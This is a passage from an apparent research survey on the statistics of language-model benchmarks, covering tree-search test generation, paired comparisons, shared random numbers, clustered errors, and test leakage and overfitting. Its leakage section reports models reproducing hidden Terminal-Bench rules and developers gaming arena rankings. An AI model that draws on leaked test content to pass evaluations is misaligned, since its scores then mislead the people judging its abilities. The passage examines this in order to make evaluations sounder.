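To choose the next node, PrismBench uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances promising branches against neglected ones. It usually picks the child node with the highest value of

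$$\frac{v}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_p}{N}}$$

where $v$ is the node's running score, $N$ is the number of visits to it, $N_p$ is the number of visits to its parents, and $C$ is 1.414. The second term is large for nodes that the search has rarely visited. Sometimes PrismBench picks a child at random instead, so that one unlucky result doesn't close off a branch.

The search has three phases. In the first, success raises a node's score, so the search moves towards the hardest tasks the target can handle. In the second, failure raises the score, so the search concentrates on weak spots. In the third, PrismBench writes five variations of the tasks at each weak spot, to distinguish a persistent weakness from a single mistake or a badly written task.

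Majdinasab and colleagues ran eight models through this process three times each. A run took between 183 queries (Llama 3.1 8B) and 1,363 (GPT-OSS-20B) and cost $8 to $24. They argue that the results are comparable because every target starts at the same point, under the same rules and with the same generator. They are partly right, because two targets that reach "recursion, medium" get different tasks of the same kind, so over many visits neither should have an advantage at that node. But the targets may visit quite different nodes, so an average over those nodes reflects both a target's skill and which nodes it visited.

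Comparing failure rates across separate trees can be misleading. Llama 4 Scout failed 38% of its hard and very hard tasks involving loops, compared with 67% for GPT-4o, but Scout's tree contained only about 33 nodes at those two levels, while GPT-4o's contained about 125. Majdinasab and colleagues attribute Scout's high success rates to how few of the deeper nodes it reached. When they weighted success by the number of visits, Scout dropped well below the other leading models.

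Another weakness of PrismBench's success rate is that each target writes its own tests. If a target makes the same mistake about a task in both its solution and its tests, the wrong solution can pass. GPT-4o also sometimes failed with a correct solution because it had written faulty tests.

### What if everyone gets the same tree?

A generator could also write the whole tree in advance, with one fixed question at each node and a fixed rule for which question follows a right or wrong answer. This would give up TreeEval's protection against leaks, but any number of models could take the test, including models that don't exist yet.

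A researcher could save a finished TreeEval tree and give its questions to other models. The questions would mostly work, because TreeEval's instructions tell GPT-4 to write questions that need no further context. The saved tree would still reflect the two models whose answers shaped it, because it has more questions on subjects where those two tied.

There are two ways to use a frozen tree. Each target can answer every question, or it can answer only those on the path that its own answers select. Suppose a tree has three questions, and targets A and B have these chances of getting each one right:

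| Question | Who gets it on the path version | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Everyone | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hard follow-up | Targets that got the root right | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Easy follow-up | Targets that got the root wrong | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If both targets answer all three questions, their expected scores are

$$A: \frac{0.8+0.5+0.9}{3} = 0.733 \qquad B: \frac{0.5+0.2+0.7}{3} = 0.467$$

and A leads by 0.267.

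If they follow their own paths, each answers the root and one follow-up. A gets the hard follow-up 80% of the time, so its chance of answering its follow-up correctly is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$. B gets each follow-up half the time, so its chance is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.45$. The expected scores are now

$$A: \frac{0.8+0.58}{2} = 0.69 \qquad B: \frac{0.5+0.45}{2} = 0.475$$

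and A's lead shrinks to 0.215.

The lead shrinks because A does better on the root question and so gets the harder follow-up more often. A's lead over B is 0.3 on the hard follow-up and 0.2 on the easy one, but only 0.13 on the follow-ups they actually get.

On longer paths, the weaker model can even score higher. Suppose the root leads to three hard follow-ups or three easy ones. A gets each hard one right with probability 0.2 and each easy one with probability 0.95, while B's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. A is better at every question in the tree, but its expected path score is 46%, compared with 50% for B.

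Paths also reduce how often two targets answer the same questions. In the three-question example, both get the hard follow-up if both pass the root, and both get the easy one if both fail it. If their results at the root are independent, the chance of meeting the same follow-up is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

In practice, models often find the same questions hard, which would raise this figure, but with these success rates it can't exceed 0.7. The targets can separate at each further branching, and in a true tree their paths never rejoin. Once they separate, one target can get an unusually tricky question that the other never sees, whereas a tricky shared question affects both.

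Scores from a shared tree are comparable when every target answers every question, because the tree is then just a shared test set with some structure. When targets take different branches, we can still compare their results on any question they both reach, provided that they see the same text before it. To compare their average scores along paths of different difficulty, we need a correction that gives more credit for harder questions. In the example, A leads by 0.13 on the follow-ups. Subtracting the two targets' average success rate on each follow-up from their results would raise that lead to 0.265, close to the 0.25 we would see if both targets answered both follow-ups.

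That correction requires knowing how hard each question is, which usually means having a group of models answer the whole tree first. Asking every target every question removes the need for it. This takes more questions (a tree with five levels and two branches at each node has 31, while a single path through it has five), but 31 short questions cost very little to run. Paths are more attractive when each item is an expensive task, such as a long programming job.

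### Follow-ups that depend on the conversation

All of this assumes that a follow-up makes sense whatever the target said before, which may not be true in a conversation. *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (2024) discusses this problem in MT-Bench, a test with fixed two-turn conversations. Some of MT-Bench's second questions are about a particular example from the model's previous reply, so they don't work if the reply gave no such example. A frozen tree can avoid this by using only self-contained questions, or by giving every target the same prepared conversation before each follow-up. *CAMB* (2025), a test on aircraft maintenance, does something similar with fault trees, which trace a fault step by step to its possible causes. It splits each tree into levels and supplies the reasoning from the earlier levels before asking for the next level.

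*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* also found that models generally answer follow-ups more accurately after getting the first question right than after getting it wrong. The example above ignores this, giving A a 0.5 chance on the hard follow-up whether or not it got the root question right. On a path, a real model would tend to receive the hard follow-up when it is most likely to answer it correctly. Correcting path scores with success rates from models that answered the whole tree could therefore be slightly inaccurate.

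No published evaluation seems to take a tree written by a model, freeze it and give it to many targets. BioCypher documents a tool for building conversations with predefined questions and branching paths, so the software exists. *LLM-Quest Benchmark*, a small independent project, has six models play the same branching text adventures, but people wrote the adventures. PrismBench may be the closest. It can reuse tasks from earlier runs instead of writing new ones, an option Majdinasab and colleagues added to save money. Targets that reached the same node could then get the same task, but each would still take its own path through the tree, so the problem with Llama 4 Scout's scores would remain.

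## Why does giving every model the same questions reduce variability?

Randomly assigning separate sets of questions to the target models would be fair over many tests, but researchers usually run a test only once, and one model may get easier questions. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a ten-point gap between two models is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference if both answered the same questions.

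How much sharing the questions helps depends on the pair of models, and for some pairs it helps very little. Some short algebra shows why.

### Variance, standard error and covariance

If a researcher repeated a test many times with new questions each time, a target might score 70%, then 74%, then 66%. The *variance* measures how widely these scores scatter. It is the average of each score's squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is roughly the typical distance from the mean.

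For a single item that a target gets right (1) or wrong (0), the variance depends only on the chance of success. If that chance is 0.7, the average is 0.7, a right answer lies 0.3 above it and a wrong answer lies 0.7 below it. The variance is

$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

In general it is $p(1-p)$ for a chance of success $p$.

A test score is an average over many items, and averaging $n$ independent items divides the variance by $n$. The score's standard deviation is called its *standard error*. With 100 items, this target's standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/100} = 0.046$, or 4.6 percentage points. About 95% of repeated tests would give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the long-run average.

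To compare two targets, A and B, we also need to know whether their scores tend to be high or low at the same time. In one repetition of the test, let $a$ be A's score minus A's average score, and let $b$ be the same for B. The *covariance* of the two scores is the average of the product $ab$ over all repetitions. It is positive if A tends to score above its average when B does, and negative if A tends to score above its average when B scores below its own.

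The gap between the two scores then lies $a-b$ from its average, and

$$(a-b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2ab$$

Averaging each term over all repetitions gives

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

If A and B get independently drawn items, $b$ averages zero whatever $a$ is, so the covariance is zero and the noise in both scores adds up. On shared items, an unusually hard question tends to lower both scores, which makes the covariance positive, so the last term reduces the noise in the gap.

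### A worked example

Suppose a generator writes 100 items, and each is equally likely to be easy or hard. Two targets have these chances of success:

| Target | Easy item | Hard item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The true gap is 0.10, but each score is noisy for two reasons. *Data noise* comes from which items the generator happened to write, since a set with 55 hard items lowers every target's score. *Prediction noise* comes from a target answering the same item differently each time, as when A gets a hard item right on only half of its attempts.

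We can calculate the two kinds of variance separately. A's chance of success is 0.2 above its average on an easy item and 0.2 below it on a hard one, so its data variance is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ per item. Its prediction variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ on easy items and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ on hard ones, which averages 0.17. The two add up to 0.21, the same total we got above from $p(1-p)$. For B, the data variance is also 0.04 and the prediction variance is 0.20, for a total of 0.24.

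On separate sets of 100 items, the covariance is zero and the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 0.24}{100}} = 0.067$$

On a shared set, both targets are 0.2 above their averages on every easy item and 0.2 below on every hard one. The covariance is therefore $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ per item, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 + 0.24 - 2 \times 0.04}{100}} = 0.061$$

This is a modest improvement. B, the weaker target, would outscore the stronger one about 7% of the time on separate sets and 5% on a shared set. Separate sets would be as precise as the shared set if each target got about 122 items.

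The improvement is small because most of the noise here is prediction noise. The two targets make their random slips independently, even on the same item, so sharing items leaves these slips untouched. To reduce them, the researcher can ask each target every question many times and average the results. With enough repetition only data noise remains:

| Answers per item | Separate sets | Shared set |
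|---|---|---|
| One | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| Many, averaged | 0.028 | 0 |

The zero occurs in this example only because A leads by exactly 0.10 on both kinds of item. If B's chances were 0.85 and 0.35 instead, its average would still be 0.6, but A's lead would be 0.05 on easy items and 0.15 on hard ones. With many answers averaged, the standard error would be 0.032 on separate sets and 0.005 on a shared one. A shared set leaves some data noise whenever the gap varies from item to item.

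### How large is the gain on real tests?

Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, applied this reasoning to language model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary population of similar questions. He recommends a *paired comparison*, which subtracts one target's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error from those differences. This requires no extra testing if both targets have already answered the same questions.

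In his example, two targets' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. (Correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1.) He leaves prediction noise out. Miller reports that pairing cuts the variance of the gap by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but this seems to be an arithmetic slip. Each target's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so his own formula gives

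$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} - \frac{2}{24} = \frac{1}{12}$$

which is a cut of one half. A cut of a third would need a correlation of 1/3. When two targets have equal variances, the share of the variance that pairing removes is simply their correlation.

The slip also affects Miller's estimate of how many questions a test needs. He calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a true gap of three points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. With the corrected variance, it needs about 727. But both figures assume no prediction noise. If each target answers every question once, and its answers vary as much as in another of Miller's examples, his formula gives about 3,600. His recommended minimum of 1,000 questions for new tests therefore still seems reasonable, and is perhaps too low.

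Wang measured the noise on real tests, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he worked out how large a gap between two typical models must be before it is statistically significant at the 5% level. He assumed that the models solve about half the problems:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
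| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the detectable gap from 11 points to 8. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4, because each removes most of one kind of noise and none of the other.

Wang found that with one answer per question, the variance of a paired gap is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of the models. This is about half the variance that separate sets would give. Pairing reduced the variance by only 18% in the worked example, where model A had about a 50% chance of answering even the hard items correctly. In real tests, a model gets many questions right nearly every time or hardly ever. Data noise then makes up a larger part of each score's variance, so pairing can remove more of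 that variance.

Wang also finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise once the comparison is paired. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Wang thinks this is because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the same questions are hard for different models. When models already share a test set, asking each question several times may therefore help more than writing new questions.

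One of his examples compares two training runs that started from the same model, tested on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. In a paired analysis, the gap was 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive training checkpoints raised that ratio to 3.5, which is very unlikely to be chance.

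The balance between the two kinds of noise can change. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger when Wang set the models to answer with little randomness, though the total stayed about the same. All his data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the finding may not carry over to tests of behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides a little evidence that it might. Kaplan tracked behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and found that the model's own varying answers caused more noise than the judge did.

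Averaging can also detect gaps that hardly matter. Wang imagines two models taking a test of 100 true-or-false questions. One has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and the other has a 61% chance. With enough repetition, the one-point gap becomes statistically certain. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score 100%.

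### Sharing the random numbers as well as the questions

People who run computer simulations have long used the same idea, which they call *common random numbers*. Suppose a researcher simulates an epidemic with and without a vaccine. If she gives both simulations the same random numbers, a chance outbreak can occur in both, and its effect mostly cancels when she subtracts one result from the other. As in the formula above, *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that shared random inputs make the covariance positive, while independent runs leave it at zero. A shared test set is a version of this technique, with questions in place of random numbers.

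A simulation usually takes its random numbers from one stream, so if a simulated vaccine prevents or adds a single event, every later event can receive a different number than it would have without the vaccine. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* shows how this can cancel the benefit of using the same random numbers in both runs. Branching tests have a similar problem, because two target models that take different branches can then get different questions.

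Sharing a test set does not always reduce variability. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces common random numbers back to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall and gives a counterexample to the claim that they always reduce variance. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that the gain depends on the correlation between the two outcomes. The same problem could arise in a test for language models. Suppose half the items are about algebra and half about history. Model A succeeds with probability 0.9 on algebra and 0.5 on history, and model B is the reverse. The covariance between their scores on an item is then −0.04, and on 100 items the standard error of the gap between their average scores is 0.065 with separate sets and 0.071 with a shared one. Such pairs are probably rare, because Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models, and the similarities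 Wang found are consistent with this.

Researchers can also give the models the same source of prediction noise. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave two models the same random numbers for these choices. If the two models were identical copies, they would write identical answers, and their scores would match on every question. With separate random numbers, one copy would usually look slightly better by luck. The method changes how the two models' answers correlate, but not how varied each model's answers are.

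In their main example, Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, on college computer science questions. Sharing the random numbers gave the same precision with 40% fewer answers. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and practically disappeared for very different ones. The method requires access to the models' token probabilities and works only if both models use the same set of tokens. This makes it most useful to a developer comparing versions of its own model.

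Sharing random numbers leaves the true average gap unchanged, but it can change a *win rate*, the share of questions on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Similar models more often write equally good answers when they share random numbers, so there are more ties and fewer wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues ranked six models by average win rate on 500 questions, with ten answers to each. With separate random numbers, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed copy of it were statistically tied for first, at 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, the original was clearly first, with 36.7% to the copy's 35.6%.

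### When two generator runs differ

In the worked example, the generator wrote each item independently, so a large enough set would always end up close to half hard. A real generator might not behave like this. When it writes many items in one run, an early choice of topic or style can affect all the others. Suppose one run produces 40% hard items and another produces 60%. The two targets' expected scores are then:

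| Target | Run with 40% hard items | Run with 60% hard items |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.56 |

If both targets get the same set, A leads by 0.10 whichever set it is. If A gets the easier set and B the harder one, A appears to lead by 0.18. If they swap sets, A appears to lead by only 0.02.

Writing more items in each run does not solve this. Suppose every run is equally likely to produce 40% or 60% hard items, and each target answers each item once. The standard error of the gap is:

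| Items per run | A separate run for each target | One shared run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.088 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.006 |

With separate runs, the standard error cannot fall below about 0.057, because a run that tends to produce harder items will keep doing so however long it gets. With a shared run, the standard error keeps falling towards zero as the run gets longer.

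A simple model makes it clear which kinds of luck cancel and which do not. We can write the score of target $t$ on item $i$ from generator run $g$ as a sum:

$$Y_{tgi} = \mu + T_t + G_g + I_{gi} + (TG)_{tg} + e_{tgi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The other terms have these meanings, and the last two columns show what happens to them when we subtract B's score from A's:

| Term | Meaning | Same items | Different runs |
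|---|---|---|---|
| $T_t$ | How good the target is | Stays (this is what we want to measure) | Stays |
| $G_g$ | How easy the run is for targets in general | Cancels | Stays |
| $I_{gi}$ | How easy the item is compared with the rest of its run | Cancels | Stays, but shrinks with more items |
| $(TG)_{tg}$ | How well the run happens to suit this target | Stays | Stays |
| $e_{tgi}$ | Everything else, including prediction noise | Stays, but shrinks with more items | Stays, but shrinks with more items |

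If the terms are independent and each has the same variance for both targets, the variance of the gap over $n$ items is

$$\text{shared: } \; 2\sigma^2_{TG} + \frac{2\sigma^2_e}{n} \qquad\quad \text{different runs: } \; 2\sigma^2_G + 2\sigma^2_{TG} + \frac{2\sigma^2_I + 2\sigma^2_e}{n}$$

Giving every model the same questions removes $\sigma^2_G$ and $\sigma^2_I$. Adding questions shrinks every term divided by $n$. Neither reduces $\sigma^2_{TG}$, the variance from the interaction between generator run and target model.

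The interaction was zero in the worked example because a harder set lowered both targets' scores by the same amount. In practice, one run might produce mostly questions about wars and another mostly questions about trade, and A might do better on the questions about wars. Averaging over several runs would reduce this kind of interaction, but not an advantage that A has on every test it writes, since further runs by A would repeat it. Reducing that advantage would require using other models as generators.

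*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies the same kind of model to judges and estimates its terms from 350,000 judgments. The interaction between target and judge shrinks with more judges but not with more items. When a single current model scored answers to MT-Bench questions one at a time, real differences between the targets could account for at most 80% of the variance, even with unlimited items. The other 20% came from judges disagreeing about particular targets. Using a single generator would impose the same kind of limit, though nobody seems to have measured it.

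Indirect evidence suggests that the interaction matters. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly assembled 1,000-question tests in four ways, each with a different mix of subjects. When they compared the methods two at a time, a model's ranks differed significantly in about 53% of cases for English questions. This shows that changing the mix can help some models and hurt others, but it doesn't show how much the mix varies between generator runs, because the questions came from existing benchmarks.

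*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a test of 95 tasks that require software tools. The tasks stayed the same, but a model rewrote the marking criteria in every run. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. At that average, independent luck on each task could by itself produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points. The new criteria may have added to the variation, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

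Other tests gave steadier results. *Encyclo-K* (2025) combines statements from a collection into questions, using a random seed to choose the statements, and reports stable scores and rankings over five completely different question sets. In *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules with exceptions, eight models took 20 different random versions. Differences between models and kinds of question accounted for about 95% of the variance in scores, so the choice of version had little effect. However, all 20 versions used the same "easy" setting, so difficulty stayed fixed, unlike in the example above. A model that writes questions freely does not reliably follow a difficulty setting, as Yuan and colleagues found when they asked for particular levels.

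### A steadier gap, but not a steadier score

Sharing items does not make a single score more precise. In the worked example, A's score has a standard error of 0.046 whether or not B answers the same items. If the shared set comes from the run with 60% hard items, A's expected score is 0.66, although A would average 0.70 over many runs. The set still gives the right gap between A and B, but a customer who wants to know how often A will answer correctly gets a figure four points too low.

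In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) use this difference to save money. Suppose a developer tests a model and three updated versions of it, and all four give the same answer to a question. The developer can calculate how much each update improved the model without marking that answer, because its score cancels from every difference, but still needs to mark it to report the original model's own score. In tests on two small models, the method removed 56% of the marking for one and 90% for the other, beyond what was saved by never marking the same answer twice.

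The size of the uncertainty also depends on what someone wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds noise only to estimates of generalized accuracy, so their margins of error are wider. NIST compared 22 leading models and found that some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

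A researcher who runs the same test five times and reports how much the scores vary has measured only prediction noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line, because its margins of error are based only on this kind of variation. Those margins are correct for the exact tasks in the test but too narrow for any claim about similar tasks.

### Related items count for less

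All the standard errors so far assume that the items within a set are independent, given the run. Model-written items often aren't, because several may come from the same passage, be variations on one template, or share a parent in a question tree. If A misunderstands a passage, it may get every question about it wrong. 100 related questions therefore contain less information than 100 unrelated ones.

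Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*. If every group has $m$ items, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores on two items from the same group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which turns grade-school maths questions into templates and fills in new details. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74 for the small model he tested. With ten variants of each template, the design effect is therefore $1 + 9 \times 0.74 = 7.7$, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. In Qiu's experiment, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error ignores which problems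 share a template, and with ten templates its margins contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Pairing doesn't remove this problem, because the gap between two targets can also vary from group to group. Miller's solution is to calculate *clustered* standard errors. For each item, take A's score minus B's, and subtract the average gap over the whole test to get $d$. Then add up $d$ within each group, square each group's total, and add the squares:

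$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{groups}} \Big(\sum_{\text{items in group}} d\Big)^2}$$

If a group's items all favour A by more than usual, their deviations from the average add up and the standard error grows, while deviations in opposite directions cancel. In real results for single models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times for RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage.

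Correcting for the correlation between related questions can change which models appear to differ. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) presents a test of industrial maintenance with about 45 questions generated from each rule. Scores on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.90, so the whole test was equivalent to roughly 130 independent observations. The three leading models scored within one point of each other, and the test could not separate them. Treating every question as independent made the evidence for a difference between the top two look about three times stronger than it was.

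Kaplan phrases each question six ways but avoids the mistake by counting all six as one observation. He also compares two samples of answers from the same model, where the true gap is zero. If these comparisons produce significant gaps much more often than expected, the test's margins of error are wrong.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the usual margins of error are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, even when the items are unrelated. Clustered margins of error have the same weakness. Many of the generated tests described earlier are that small, including the 50-question sets that AutoBencher uses to compare topics.

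A set from a single generator run is an extreme case because the whole test is one group. No formula can estimate from that set alone how different another run would have been. Qiu had the same problem with SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. When he drew 40 tasks from one project and estimated the uncertainty by resampling projects, the margins never contained the true score, since there was only one project to resample. He got good margins by estimating the variation between projects from other models' published results. For a model-written test, the equivalent is to run the generator several times with the same instructions, give every target all the sets, and check how much the gaps change between sets.

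## What happens when a fixed test set leaks or has to be replaced?

Scores on a shared test set are comparable only because its items never change, but a fixed set eventually stops being a useful test. Developers train on the items, by accident or on purpose, and researchers use scores on them to pick the best of many models. Scores approach the maximum, as they did on GSM8K.

Reference answers can also go out of date. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, has a reference answer saying that recreational cannabis is illegal everywhere in Asia. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens* that Thailand decriminalised cannabis for a time after the test came out, so a model that gave the up-to-date answer during that period would have lost a point.

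Even a test set that never leaks is only one sample of the possible questions. Developers often plot a model's score during training, and Wang warns that two such curves can stay clearly apart because of the particular questions in the set. Repeating the comparison on a new set would reveal this.

### When the answers are in the training text

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents some of the most direct evidence of leakage so far. It covers four base models, which have been trained only to continue text, not to hold conversations. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and a question, then stopping it once it has answered. In this study, the researchers let each model keep writing and checked whether the extra text contained other items from the same test. They counted an item as leaked only if the complete question, any answer options and the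 reference answer all matched, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval's programming problems with their solutions. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), 80% of GSM8K and 35% of GPQA. After solving one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order, including a typo from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and nothing from OpenBookQA or GPQA.

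The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The leak is hard to dispute, but the new ranking is less certain, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked items without having seen them. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. Only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so ERNIE solved about 86% of those, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, it solved 97% of the items that had not leaked and 99% of those that had. Either ERNIE is good at these questions anyway, or it had also memorised the items that it didn't write out. Only new questions of the same kind could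 settle this.

Leaks can also show up in models that work as agents. In Terminal-Bench, hidden tests check an agent's work on each task. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that seemed to come from the hidden tests, since they appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything it had read during the task. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. One task asks for a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the instructions mention none.

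That example could be a good guess, because harmony textbooks give conventional ranges. An earlier audit's result is harder to explain as guessing. Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* partly repeats their audit.

All these benchmarks existed before the models that leaked them, and a model-written set has no special protection once someone publishes it.

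### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a score without seeing the test items, for instance by training on thousands of similar questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and measures it with MaxxBench, which takes 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the original tasks and 68.0% of the changed ones.

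The researchers suggest that the models have overfitted to the familiar tasks. This may well be right, but the changed tasks could also be harder. The comparison doesn't include a model that nobody had tuned towards the original tasks, so it can't show how much harder the changed ones are, if at all.

Tests written by models may be especially easy to practise for. Anyone with the generator and its instructions can produce unlimited items in the same style. Replacing the test set would not help, because the new items would also resemble the practice ones.

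### Picking the winner on the same set

*Adaptive overfitting* happens when people use repeated scores on one test set to choose between models. It can happen without leaked items or practice. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on the same 500 items. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average be about 73.8%. The developer releases that version and reports a score that is almost four points too high.

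Combining models can make this much worse. If 101 answer sheets for a test of 500 true-or-false questions are filled in by tossing coins, the best sheet will score about 56%. But if the developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote on each question, the combined sheet will score about 64% on this test and about 50% on any other.

Image recognition researchers used the same test sets for almost a decade with little sign that the tests were becoming unreliable. When Recht and colleagues carefully rebuilt two of the best-known sets, accuracy generally fell on the new images, but the models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones. In theory, though, a popular test should become unreliable quickly. If people choose $k$ models without looking at earlier scores on a test of $n$ items, the largest error in the scores grows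 roughly as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they use earlier scores to build later models, it can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been 62%.

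The similarity matters because a test set that happens to suit one model also suits similar models. If two models make nearly the same mistakes, testing the second adds almost no further chance of a misleadingly high score. In the example with 20 versions, a correlation of 0.75 between the versions' scores would cut the winner's unearned advantage from 3.8 points to 1.9.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many classifiers one could test on 50,000 images with at most a 5% risk that any score was off by more than one percentage point. The usual method allows about 257,000, and accounting for similarity between the classifiers allows roughly four times as many. These figures assume that nobody uses earlier scores to choose later models, but they also prove that enough similarity helps when people do.

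The argument probably applies to language models too, since Wang finds that models with similar overall accuracy tend to get the same questions right. But many generated tests have only a few hundred items. The standard error of a score is ten times larger on 500 items than on 50,000, so choosing the model with the highest score can reward luck much more. Similarity between models also doesn't prevent leaked answers from inflating scores.

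Recent evidence suggests that developers select models this way. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google could test multiple variants on chatbot arenas in ways that gamed the rankings. These arenas are websites where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers. An arena has no fixed test set, but a developer who keeps only the best-scoring variant benefits from luck in the same way.

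### Can a new set replace the old one?

The obvious response is to have the generator write a new set, but the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Three projects have checked whether their new sets match their old ones.

HalluLens measures how often models make things up. For its short-answer test, Llama 3.1 70B writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages each time someone runs it. Bang and colleagues recognise that changing the questions conflicts with reproducibility, so they try to keep the difficulty constant. They use a page's position in Wikipedia's network of links to estimate how often its subject appears in training text. They then sort the pages into ten groups by this estimate and draw 500 from each, so every set has the same mixture of famous and obscure subjects.

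They ran the test three times on 13 models:

| Measure | Average standard deviation between runs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 0.64 points | 1% to 83% |
| Wrong when it did answer | 1.01 points | 27% to 85% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 0.56 points | 9% to 53% |

The variation between runs is tiny compared with the differences between models. It is also about as small as it could be, because with 5,000 questions chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points in the share of correct answers. The new sets therefore seem to have been equally hard, although three runs could easily miss an occasional set that is unusually hard or easy.

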